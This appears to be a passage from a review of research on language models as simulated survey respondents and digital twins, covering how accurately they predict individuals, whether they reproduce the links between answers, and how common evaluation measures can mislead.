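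Low correlations also limit how much twins can reduce the number of people a study must recruit. If a researcher surveys some people and uses twins to reduce random error, the variance can fall by at most the square of the correlation. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) applies this limit to the Twin-2K-500 experiments. The highest correlation for any task was 0.26, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7%, so surveying 1,000 people and adding twins would be no more precise than surveying 1,072 people without them. In most of the other comparisons, the twins' answers contained very little information about individuals, even when the simulated group effect looked plausible.

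### Why more information helped in one study but not the other

Detailed information about each person added twelve points of accuracy in Park and colleagues' study but almost nothing in Peng and colleagues'. Park and colleagues' use of a newer model can't explain the difference, because their gain was also twelve points with GPT-4o (from 56.2% to 68.3%).

Scoring explains part of the difference. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the GSS, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit, which makes all methods look more alike. The personality test allows a fairer comparison. The error on that test fell from 0.65 to 0.47 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which with partial credit would be a rise in accuracy from about 0.84 to 0.88, still far more than 0.002.

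The most likely explanation is that the questions in the first study were more similar to the information the model already had. To predict a person's view of sex before marriage, the model could use their view of sex between teenagers. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, and the results of a personality test or a finance quiz may not help much in predicting those answers.

Park and colleagues' results from economic games support this explanation. They used the same people and model as for the GSS, but the participants made decisions about money instead of giving opinions. The model's average error, as a share of the range of possible choices, was 0.27 when it was given demographics and 0.29 when it was given interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. More information about the participants' lives and opinions didn't help the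 model predict how much they would share or risk.

Given suitable information about a person, a model can produce answers closer to that person's than to a generic respondent's. On the General Social Survey, simulations based on demographics agreed with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the actual person 61% of the time. When the model also had the person's interview and survey answers, it agreed with the no-information simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

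### Language models and ordinary statistics

It is also useful to compare language models with a statistical program trained on other people's answers, as Ku and colleagues did in their study of Taiwanese voters. The models saw 28 answers and had to predict 14 others, each related to at least one of the 28, so the task was easier than predicting behavior in an unfamiliar situation. The prompt also gave the share of the population that chose each answer, so the models didn't need to know what Taiwanese people think.

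| Method | Exact matches | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 46.6% | 0 |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned from about 960 other respondents who answered the same 14 questions, while the language models had no such examples. Ku and colleagues point out that the best language model reached about 90% of the random forest's accuracy, but always naming the most common answer reached 80%. The random forest scored nearly 12 points higher than always naming the most common answer, and the best language model gained less than half as much.

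Accuracy depended strongly on the topic. The language models correctly predicted 67% of answers about which party would best improve welfare, a question closely tied to party loyalty. They correctly predicted only 23% of answers about Taiwan's future, which used an 11-point scale from independence to unification, while the random forest predicted 56%. Ku and colleagues think answers on this scale are hard to predict because it combines several attitudes. They also think safety training may have made the models evasive.

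They also argue that language models preserve the variety of human opinion better than the random forest does. The spread ratios support this on average, but a model with a high ratio can still predict individual answers badly. On the question about Taiwan's future, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss had ratios of 1.12 and 1.24, so their simulated voters disagreed more than real ones, and most of the individual predictions were wrong.

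Park and colleagues' results show roughly how many human answers a language model can replace. They trained decision trees on GSS answers from varying numbers of other participants.

| People who had answered the question | Accuracy of the decision trees |
|---|---|
| 25 | 57.6% |
| 100 | 66.9% |
| 200 | 69.8% |
| 841 | 72.6% |

Trained on answers from 200 people, the trees did about as well as Opus 5.5 did with an interview. Trained on answers from 841, they matched the combined simulation's 72.8%. So when several hundred people have already answered a question, a language model that hasn't seen their answers has no clear advantage in predicting the next person's answer. The language model is more useful for questions that nobody has answered yet, because the trees can't be trained on those.

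Combining the two approaches worked better than either alone. Park and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews and answers, including their answers to the questions it would have to predict, and it reached 75.2%. When they trained it with demographics only, it reached 62.2%, so most of the benefit came from the detailed information about each person.

### A commercial claim to the record

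The company Semilattice claims the best result so far for its system Anacreon. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a version, built for one of the company's customers, that simulates small merchants who take card payments in person. Anacreon clusters public writing by its authors' styles, then trains a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B for each cluster rather than for each person. The system kept 400 of these models.

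In the median cluster, accuracy was 0.775 on rating scales, scored with partial credit, and 0.679 on multiple-choice questions, scored by exact match. Dahiya calls the first figure the state of the art, comparing it with 0.748 in Peng and colleagues' study and 0.717 in Toubia and colleagues'. In the paper's table, Dahiya describes this comparison as only indicative, since the studies used different people, questions and measures.

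A bigger problem is that the merchants did not fill in a questionnaire, although the abstract refers to a "large, externally sourced survey". A language model read their public writing, made up survey questions that the text seemed to answer, and recorded the answers. Anacreon's score therefore measures agreement with another model's reading of what merchants wrote. The merchants might have answered differently if asked. There was also no second round of answers to measure human consistency.

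About 90% of the rating-scale questions originally produced agreement, so a model that always agreed would have scored well. To prevent this, Dahiya included each non-neutral question in a positive and a negative form. The predictions were still too positive by 0.44 scale points on average, and the errors within a typical cluster had a standard deviation of about 1.85 points. On a five-point scale, an accuracy of 0.775 means an average miss of only 0.9 points, so many predictions were probably exactly right and some were near the wrong end of the scale. Dahiya acknowledges that the study hasn't shown whether Anacreon correctly predicts the share of a population that gives each answer.

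### Centaur and predicting the next choice

Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. They built it by training Llama 3.1 70B on people's decisions instead of their opinions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the training data as more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments.

Digital twins performed worse when Peng and colleagues built them with Centaur, which was trained on human choices, instead of GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest that Centaur's older Llama base model, the format of their prompts or the unfamiliar questions could be responsible, so the result doesn't show that training on human choices is a mistake.

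Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than simulating a whole experiment, because the model is given the person's actual earlier choices. In a simulation, it has to continue from its own earlier choices, so its errors can build up.

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and stays with the same machine 90% of the time. A model that puts the chance of staying at 95% predicts the right choice 90% of the time, and its average log score is 0.35, slightly worse than the best possible 0.33. But when the model generates a series of choices by sampling from its own probabilities, it stays with each machine for an average of 20 turns, compared with the person's 10. If it always makes the most probable choice, it never switches. A good score on the next choice alone doesn't show that a model can replace a participant. Researchers also need to let the model complete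 the experiment on its own and compare the whole series of choices with those of real people.

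## Do correct answer shares make realistic respondents?

A survey respondent answers several questions, and one answer often helps predict the others. A simulated population can have the right percentage of yes answers to every question and still consist of people unlike anyone in the real population.

### What the totals leave open

In the town where 60 of 100 residents want a swimming pool and 50 would accept a higher tax, at least 10 residents must want both, because 60 and 50 add up to 110. At most 50 can want both. Any overlap from 10 to 50 fits the totals. In general, if shares p and q of a population say yes to two questions, then

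max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share saying yes to both ≤ min(p, q).

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds, and they are often wide. Wu and Xiao give an example from a 2019 Pew survey, in which 52.1% of respondents had credit-card debt and 40.6% had a car loan. These percentages add up to less than 100%, so the share with both debts could be anything from 0 to 40.6%. The actual share was 28.0%. Multiplying the two percentages, which assumes the debts are unrelated, gives 21.1% and misses about a quarter of the people with both.

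Information about a third question may not help. In this survey, also knowing how each debt relates to owning investments leaves the bounds at 0 and 40.6%. Assuming that the debts are unrelated among people with the same investment answer gives an estimate of 21.2%.

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, describe the extreme case. Suppose half of one town wants both the pool and the tax, and the other half wants neither. In a second town, half want only the pool and half want only the tax. Both questions split 50–50 in both towns, but no one in the first town gives the same pair of answers as anyone in the second.

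The *odds ratio* is a common measure of the link between two yes-or-no answers. In the Pew survey, about 54% of people with credit-card debt had a car loan, compared with 26% of everyone else. The odds of having a car loan were about 3.3 times as high for people with credit-card debt. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two debts were unrelated.

### Testing Jev on linked answers

Wu and Xiao tested the decision model Jev on 20 two-option questions from five Pew surveys. They used only questions for which they had several answers from the same people. They first asked Jev for the probability that a randomly drawn respondent had chosen each option.

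| Answer | Share of people | Jev's probability | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women have similar workplace abilities | 63.3% | 61.3% | 1.9 |
| Has debt from medical bills | 30.0% | 32.0% | 2.0 |
| The US will be more politically divided in 2050 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 6.7 |
| Has a retirement account | 56.4% | 69.7% | 13.3 |
| Public education will improve by 2050 | 44.7% | 28.7% | 16.0 |
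| Men and women have a similar approach to parenting | 33.5% | 57.0% | 23.5 |

Jev usually predicted a respondent's answer better when it was given one of their other answers. On four political questions, knowing whether a person thought the economic system was fair lowered the Brier loss by 0.042 on average, compared with giving everyone the same average forecast. (A 50–50 forecast has a loss of 0.5.) Using known answers also made the pairs of answers more realistic. For opinions about race relations and political division in 2050, the total variation distance from the real pairs fell from 17.5% to 4.2%.

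Better predictions did not guarantee the right links between answers. Of the four political questions, the one about corporate profits was where the known answer improved predictions most, but Jev made the link too strong, with an odds ratio of 9.9 instead of 6.7. The link between views on race relations and public education was too weak, with a ratio of 2.6 instead of 7.5. The link between views on economic fairness and labor unions was almost exactly right. Since Jev made some links too strong and others too weak, strengthening or weakening all of them would not fix the problem.

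The worst case involved the question with the most accurate share in the table. Jev made the following forecasts when it was also given a respondent's sex and whether the person claimed to have traditional values.

| Group | Share who see similar workplace abilities | Jev's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Men with traditional values | 56.3% | 16.0% |
| Other men | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Women with traditional values | 62.4% | 19.7% |
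| Other women | 72.7% | 84.7% |

People with traditional values were somewhat less likely to see men and women as similar, but Jev predicted a near-total divide. The extra information made its predictions much worse, raising the Brier loss by 0.25. Telling Jev that the survey took place in September 2017 didn't solve the problem.

Jev's forecasts also contradict one another. It forecast a share of 61% for all respondents, but its forecasts for the four groups average to about a third. That average assumes that about three-quarters of respondents claimed traditional values, as the survey figures imply.

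### Building a respondent one answer at a time

A researcher can create a complete simulated person by drawing one answer, giving it to the model, drawing the next answer from the model's new probabilities, and so on. Wu and Xiao applied this method to the two debts, starting from the real shares of people with and without investments, but they calculated the resulting population exactly instead of drawing people at random.

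Only 16.1% of the simulated people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, compared with 28.0% of real people. Predicting the car loan without the simulated credit-card answer gave 16.9%. Yet using that answer reduced the overall error, measured by total variation distance, from 15.3% to 13.5%. A researcher studying financial vulnerability would see a better overall score but a worse estimate of the share of people most likely to be vulnerable. The share with both debts was too low because Jev gave too few people credit-card debt (43.7% instead of 52.1%), gave too few a car loan (30.6% instead of 40.6%), and made the link between the debts too weak, with an odds ratio of 1.7.

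Wu and Xiao also reversed the order of the questions. For any real population, the order makes no difference:

P(B) × P(C | B) = P(B and C) = P(C) × P(B | C).

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of residents want the pool and that 75% of those accept the tax, so 45% do both. When asked in the other order, it predicts that 50% accept the tax and that 70% of those want the pool, so 35% do both. The share who do both can't be 45% and also 35%, so even without a survey we know that at least one of the four predicted percentages is wrong.

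Jev failed this test in both cases that Wu and Xiao tried. In the case about race relations and how to improve them, 11.9% of the simulated people would have to change their combination of answers to turn one order's population into the other's. For the debts, the figure was 8.8%. Jev's probabilities vary slightly from call to call, but no combination of the outputs they collected brought the figure below 8.6% for race relations or 6.5% for the debts.

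If two simulated populations differ by 11.9%, at least one of them must differ from the real population by about 6% or more. The actual errors on the race questions were much larger, at 30.7% in one order and 24.2% in the other. Predicting the two later answers separately gives the same population in any order, but that population was still 23.1% off, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy.

Wu and Xiao chose their questions by hand and tested one version of Jev, so their results don't show how often such errors occur.

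### Links between group averages

A survey with a hundred questions has 4,950 pairs, so researchers often compare whole tables of correlations. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared these tables for two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer the World Values Survey as ten groups, such as women, Germans or conservatives. The first way was to name the group in the prompt. The second was to use OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 Mini with extra training on posts from Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions.

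OpinionGPT came closer than prompting to the real answer shares for eight of the ten groups. But prompting reproduced the pattern of correlations slightly better, scoring 0.158 to OpinionGPT's 0.090, where 1 means an identical pattern. Neither method came close to the 0.999 that two random halves of the human data scored against each other. OpinionGPT matched the size of the correlations slightly better, so the ranking also depends on the measure.

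Williams and colleagues sampled the answer to each question separately, so they had no simulated people with a full set of answers. They calculated the correlations from group averages instead. Suppose 80% of one neighborhood wants the pool and 80% accepts the tax, while both figures are 20% in another. The averages rise and fall together whether or not residents who want the pool are more likely than their neighbors to accept the tax.

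*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) proves that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group doesn't change the score, even though it breaks up each person's combination of answers. In the paper's data from the US part of the World Values Survey, people assembled from unrelated answers scored 0.994, when the best attainable score was about 0.995. A high score is therefore no evidence that the individuals are realistic, but a low score still shows that the model has the differences between groups wrong.

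### The respondent coverage gap

Kumagae and Kaneko propose comparing whole people. Their *respondent coverage gap* takes four steps.

1. Treat each person's answers to 100 questions as one point. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers, with each question scaled from 0 to 1.
2. For each human respondent, find the distance to the most similar simulated person.
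3. Take the distance that 95% of the human respondents stay within.
4. Divide it by the same figure for the distance from each human respondent to the most similar other human.

A result of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as a new human sample would be. A higher result means more real people have no good counterpart in the simulation. When Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the simulation with a separate group of real people, they got 1.00, as expected.

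The study tested six models on US respondents to the World Values Survey (WVS) and the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES). It divided the respondents into groups by up to eight attributes and simulated 100 people per group. The models answered one question at a time and were given up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

For comparison, two other methods created simulated people without a language model. One drew each answer independently from the group's real answer shares. The other used a *Gaussian copula*, a statistical method that keeps the answer shares and links the questions using correlations estimated from human data.

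| Source of the simulated people | WVS | ANES | WVS, shares corrected | ANES, shares corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 | – | – |
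| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 | – | – |

Every model did worse than independent draws, which ignore all links between answers. This comparison favors the statistical methods, since they use human answers from the same groups and the models don't. The last two columns are fairer to the models, because Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers until every question had the real answer shares. All six models then did better than independent draws, so their answers contain some correct information about which answers go together. But on the WVS, the best model closed only about a fifth of the distance between independent draws and a new human sample, while the copula closed three-quarters. The copula still beat every model when Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to other people from the same groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, similarly found that the best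 of 37 models only matched a copula in a survey of Lithuanian employees.

The models fail in different ways. Llama's simulated people are too similar to typical respondents, so none of them match the unusual ones. On the ANES, Qwen also produced people whose combinations of answers were unlike those of any real respondent.

Changing the temperature made almost no difference. Giving the models all of a simulated person's earlier answers helped each of them, and two then beat independent draws on one survey. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly equaled independent draws on the ANES but did worse on the WVS. No setting beat the copula. Simulating more people reduced the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the WVS, while independent draws had reached 1.00.

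### People who follow their profile too closely

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) offer an explanation for these failures. They simulated 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, each based on one real person's attributes and personal values, and compared the answers on 15 attitude questions.

The profiles explained 19% of the variance in the real answers, so the variance between profiles in the best possible guesses would also be 19% of the total human variance. In the simulations, the variance linked to the profiles was 62% of the total human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5 mini. The models therefore exaggerated the variance between profiles by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2.

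Too much of the variety in Gemini's answers comes from differences between profiles, and too little from differences between people who share one. A spread ratio would hardly reveal this problem, since Suchecki and Florès's figures imply a ratio of roughly 0.94, which looks excellent. Asking the model again doesn't restore the missing variation, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people with similar profiles.

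Exaggerating the same few attributes on every question also makes the answers too closely linked to one another. Suchecki and Florès estimated the number of independent patterns in the 15 answers, which would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and 1 if a single trait decided them all. The real answers had almost ten patterns, and the simulated answers had about five.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found the same in American politics. Models were given each respondent's demographics, party and ideology. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme, so newer and stronger models don't necessarily have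 less of this problem. The simulated citizens all behave like the politically engaged minority. Political scientists since Philip Converse in 1964 have argued that only this minority holds consistent packages of views, and that most citizens form opinions issue by issue.

### Training on whole respondents

One remedy is to teach a model which answers occur together. Huang, Li and Shao's system, FR-LLM, trains two copies of a language model on human survey data.

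- The share model sees one question at a time and learns how often people with a given background choose each answer.
- The respondent model sees whole questionnaires, with the questions in random order, and learns to predict each answer from the person's earlier ones.

The respondent model then writes 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated person. The system adjusts the questionnaires' weights until the weighted answer shares match the share model's predictions. Pollsters use the same technique when they weight a sample to match the census.

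Suppose that in the respondent model's questionnaires, 30% of people want both the pool and the tax, 20% only the pool, 20% only the tax and 30% neither. The share model predicts that 60% want the pool and 50% accept the tax. Reweighting changes the four groups to about 35%, 25%, 15% and 25%, which matches both predictions and keeps the odds ratio at 2.25. Because reweighting keeps this ratio, it can't correct the link between the two answers if the respondent model has learned it wrongly.

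Huang and colleagues tested the system on a European survey of personal values and an international survey of teachers. The table shows the errors (Jensen–Shannon divergence) with Qwen3.5-9B on the European survey, for countries not in the training data.

| Method | Error in single questions | Error in combinations of related answers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.084 | 0.175 |
| Training on separate questions | 0.014 | 0.039 |
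| Training on questions in a fixed sequence | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| FR-LLM | 0.014 | 0.009 |

FR-LLM had the smallest error for combinations of answers in all 12 cases, which covered both surveys, two base models and three kinds of test. In 11 of the 12, training on a fixed sequence of questions made the answer shares less accurate than training on separate questions, which is why FR-LLM learns the shares and the links between answers separately.

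The gains were smaller on new questions. When both the questions and the countries were new, the error in combinations was 0.045, compared with 0.061 for training on separate questions. On new questions in familiar countries, the error was 0.021, while two samples of real people differed by less than 0.001. The system also needs complete human questionnaires for training, although 1,000 respondents were enough to halve the error in one test.

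Huang and colleagues also used simulated shoppers to choose a price and a stock level for small treats. FR-LLM's choices earned the most, but they were tested on only 97 real shoppers, so its lead over sequential training could be due to chance.

### Lasting differences between people

Bang and colleagues' remedy needs no complete questionnaires from the people it simulates. They start from the fact that adding randomness weakens the excessive correlations mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. Higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes all had this effect. In a survey that asked people the same questions ten days apart, real respondents switched sides on 8.1% of the questions. With these changes, one model's simulated people switched on 15–18%. In the example of the two pool towns, the changes replace residents who have settled opinions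 with residents who answer by chance.

Their *latent-predisposition personas* instead give each simulated person some random traits that stay fixed.

1. A level of political engagement: 25% of people are highly engaged, 35% moderately and 40% barely.
2. Priorities among six values, such as tradition and security.
3. Departures from the party line on particular issues, such as being noticeably more liberal on taxes than most people with similar politics. Highly engaged people have none, and the least engaged have many.

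The researchers then sharpen the model's probabilities, which makes each person answer more consistently, and adjust the answers to match published results for the whole population and for each party.

Noise alone can produce low correlations between answers in an inconsistent simulation, so Bang and colleagues compared methods at the same level of consistency, 90% of the human level. The table gives the error in these correlations.

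| Survey | Model | Best other method | Latent-predisposition personas | Two samples of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions, asked twice | Qwen3.8-27B | 2.15 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| General Social Survey | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.36 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| Federal spending | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Policy opinions, asked twice | Gemma 4 26B | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.10 |
| General Social Survey | Gemma 4 26B | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
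| Federal spending | Gemma 4 26B | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The new personas had the smallest error in all six cases. Two human samples would also differ from each other, and the new personas cut the error beyond that difference by between a fifth and two-thirds compared with the best other method. Personas with fixed but irrelevant traits, such as hobbies, did not work nearly as well, so the improvement doesn't come from longer descriptions alone.

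Because the traits are random, they can make the simulated population more realistic without making predictions about any particular person more accurate. A simulated Republican who favors higher taxes represents the Republicans who do, but the real person whose profile was used may not share that view.

Results for GPT-6.1 Sol were mixed. The researchers couldn't sharpen its probabilities because it doesn't return any, and the new personas beat ordinary ones when the researchers adjusted its answers to the overall results, but not when they adjusted them to each party's results. Simulated people also still reacted too strongly to news stories. Reading a story about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy moved real people's views on related spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. On Qwen, the average shift was 0.64 with ordinary personas and 0.39 to 0.48 with the new ones.

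## How do evaluations confuse the two standards?

Researchers who want a realistic simulated population often test it with a score designed for predictions, which can rank a useless simulation above a perfect one.

### When the same answer for everyone beats a perfect copy

Suppose that on a five-point scale, 10% of people answer 1, 20% answer 2, 40% answer 3, 20% answer 4 and 10% answer 5. One model answers 3 for everyone. Another draws its answers at random from the true shares, so its simulated population matches the real one. In their studies of digital twins, Toubia and colleagues and Peng and colleagues measure accuracy on rating scales as

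accuracy = 1 − (average distance between simulated and real answer) / (range of the scale).

The answer 3 is right for 40% of people, one step off for another 40% and two steps off for 20%. The average distance is 0.8 steps on a range of 4, which gives an accuracy of 0.80. A random draw is off by 1.2 steps on average, so the perfect copy of the population scores only 0.70.

| Simulation | Rating-scale accuracy (higher is better) | Total variation distance (lower is better) | Ranked probability score, divided by the range (lower is better) |
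|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Draw from the true shares | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Pick any option with equal probability | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Forecast the true shares for each person | Names no single answer | 0 | 0.15 |

The perfect copy is only six points more accurate than random answers and ten points less accurate than a population in which everyone gives the same answer. A proper scoring rule doesn't change this order, because the ranked probability score for a single answer is its distance from the real answer. Only a forecast that gives probabilities instead of a single answer does well under both standards, as in the example of the town that splits 60–40 over a swimming pool.

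The best single guess depends on how it is scored. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) explains that the median is the best forecast under absolute error and the mean is the best under squared error. Exact-match accuracy is highest for the most common answer. If 40, 20, 10, 10 and 20% of people chose answers 1 to 5 respectively, the best single answer to predict for everyone would be 2 by absolute error, 2.5 by squared error and 1 by exact matches. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) therefore recommends telling forecasters in advance either how their forecasts will be scored or which quantity to report, but an instruction to answer as a certain person gives a model neither piece of information.

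This problem probably contributed to Centaur's low rank at predicting individuals in the BehaviorBench comparison. Wang and colleagues judged those predictions by accuracy, which they acknowledge is a "winner-takes-all" measure. A model can have low accuracy because its probabilities are wrong, or because it samples its answers from the right probabilities.

### Missing reference points

Another mistake is to read a model's token probabilities for a single prompt as the opinions of a population. This can make a model look too narrow, as in the first large comparisons, but it can also make an uninformed model look representative. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50% to each answer on every yes-or-no question. Its probabilities are 5 points from a group that splits 55–45 and 30 points from a group that splits 80–20. Someone who reads them as opinions would conclude that the model represents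 the first group better, although it has no information about either. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) cite evidence that this is a real risk. When researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options, models' survey answers moved toward an even split.

Comparing the 50–50 model with a guess that requires no knowledge would reveal the problem, but many evaluations include no such baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) points out that two benchmarks, WorldValuesBench and SocioBench, report how often models match people's answers but not how often a simple statistical method would.

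Evaluations also need to allow for sampling noise. The perfect copy's total variation distance in the example approaches 0 only as the number of simulated people grows. Its distance from the true shares would average about 0.08 with 100 simulated people and about 0.14 with 30. If the human shares also come from a small survey, sampling noise in that survey adds to the distance.

Wang and colleagues measured this noise by drawing samples of different sizes from their human data. As the samples grew, their distance from the full data shrank toward zero. The models' distance from the full data stopped shrinking at around 50 to 100 simulated people and stayed above zero, so the remaining error was bias that a larger simulation can't remove. With fewer simulated people, even the ranking of the models was unstable.

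### Calibration against the majority

A calibration test can also penalize a model for reporting disagreement correctly. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a task in which people read two sentences and judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair had 100 human judgments, and the dataset's creators had chosen pairs on which people were likely to disagree.

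The usual test treats the most common human judgment as the correct answer. It groups a model's predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap is the *expected calibration error*.

Baan and colleagues applied this test to an ideal forecaster that reports the exact shares of the human votes. Its most probable answer is always the majority's, so it scores 100% accuracy. But because people disagree, its average confidence is about 75%, which gives a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model that agreed with the majority on 74% of the pairs, had an error of 0.14, so the test rated it as better calibrated than the ideal forecaster.

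In the pool town, the majority answer is always yes, so a forecast of 60% for each resident would have an error of 40 points on this test. If the test compared the forecast with each resident's own answer, the same forecast would be perfectly calibrated.

Optimizing for the wrong test can look like progress. When Baan and colleagues adjusted RoBERTa's temperature, its calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjustment produced fewer very bad matches, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

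They recommend measuring the total variation distance from the human votes for each item. This works well with 100 votes but fails with one. In the pool town, the expected distance from a single resident's answer is 0.48 for the correct forecast of 60% and 0.40 for a forecast of 100%, so the measure again rewards overconfidence. Surveys usually collect many answers to each question but only one from each person, so the distance is suitable for evaluating predictions about groups, but predictions about individuals need a proper scoring rule. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes another calibration measure for labels that are themselves probabilities.

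### Decision models under both standards

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested the same models under both standards. They simulated 100 of the 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their performance, engagement and attitudes toward change at work. The models received eleven facts about each person, such as age, education, position and years with the employer. Fourteen decision models returned a probability for every point on each scale, and 47 text-generating models wrote their answers.

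A researcher can turn a decision model's probabilities into one answer per question by rounding the average, taking the most probable option or drawing an option at random. The table shows the effect of rounding and drawing on two measures. The match in answer shares is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers. The match in correlations is how closely the pattern of correlations between the 68 questions resembles the human one. Both measures equal 1 for a perfect match.

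| Source of the probabilities | Answer shares, rounded | Answer shares, drawn | Correlations, rounded | Correlations, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Liquid d1 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Clef | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Regression on the profile | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Drawing at random improved the answer shares of all 14 decision models but weakened the correlations between answers in all 14. The regression in the last row, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained on the answers of the 163 employees they did not simulate, shows why. Its random draws reproduce the answer shares almost perfectly but contain almost none of the correlations found in the human answers. The eleven facts explain very little of those correlations, and drawing each answer separately can't reproduce the rest. Weak correlations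 in random draws are therefore not evidence that the underlying probabilities are wrong.

For the second standard, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the probabilities with each person's own answers. Their baseline forecast for each person was the answer frequencies of the 163 other employees. The table shows how much better or worse than this baseline the other forecasts were, measured by the ranked probability score.

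| Forecast of a person's answers | Compared with other people's answer frequencies |
|---|---|
| Regression on the profile | 1.0% better |
| Clef, the best decision model | 6% worse |
| Jev | 18% worse |
| Equal probability for every option | 42% worse |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, the worst decision model | 55% worse |
| Decision models' rounded answers | 48–105% worse |
| Text-generating models' repeated answers | 41–104% worse |

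The figures for text-generating models come from a smaller test, in which 31 models answered 20 times for each of up to 30 people. Their repeated answers were far too similar. Some of the loss is due to chance because there were only 20 answers per person, but probably not much. When the researchers drew 20 answers from the decision models' probabilities, those models' forecasts got worse by a median of only 5 percentage points.

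The rounded answers would look much better on the usual scale. The ranked probability score of a single answer is its distance from the real one, so the rounded answers' scores correspond to a rating-scale accuracy of roughly 0.74 to 0.81, similar to or better than that of Peng and colleagues' digital twins. These accuracies alone don't show that the frequencies of other people's answers make a much better forecast.

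The decision models predicted individuals poorly mainly because their forecasts for the whole group were wrong. When the researchers replaced each person's forecast with the model's average forecast, the result was still 7–51% worse than the baseline. In this case, correcting the group's shares would improve results on both standards. Mixing each model's forecasts with the human frequencies removed nearly all of the loss, but the best mixture was only 0.9% better than the frequencies alone.

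Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that synthetic respondents based on such profiles should aim to match a sample, because the profiles reveal so little about how a person will answer. That conclusion doesn't apply to more informative profiles, such as Park and colleagues' interviews.

### What a composite score hides

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compute a *Psychometric Similarity Score* from five measures of a simulated sample, none of which tests whether a model predicts each person's answers. The match in answer shares and the match in correlations each count for 25% of the score. The internal consistency of one questionnaire counts for 20%, the differences between demographic groups for 10%, and a mediation effect for 20%. The mediation effect is the extent to which attitudes toward change affect performance through engagement.

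The mediation effect is hard to estimate from 100 people, and it can largely determine the total score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.13 lower than Claude Opus 4.8, but only 0.02 lower without the mediation measure. Leaving out the measure doesn't reverse the overall pattern, though. The newest release scored lower than its predecessor in 8 of 10 product lines with mediation included and in 9 of 10 without it.

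A high mediation score can also be misleading, because a model that produces mediation effects almost everywhere will produce the real one too. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.93, compared with 0.71 for the real answers of the same 100 people. But its answers also showed a mediation effect in six of seven other combinations of variables for which human answers show none.

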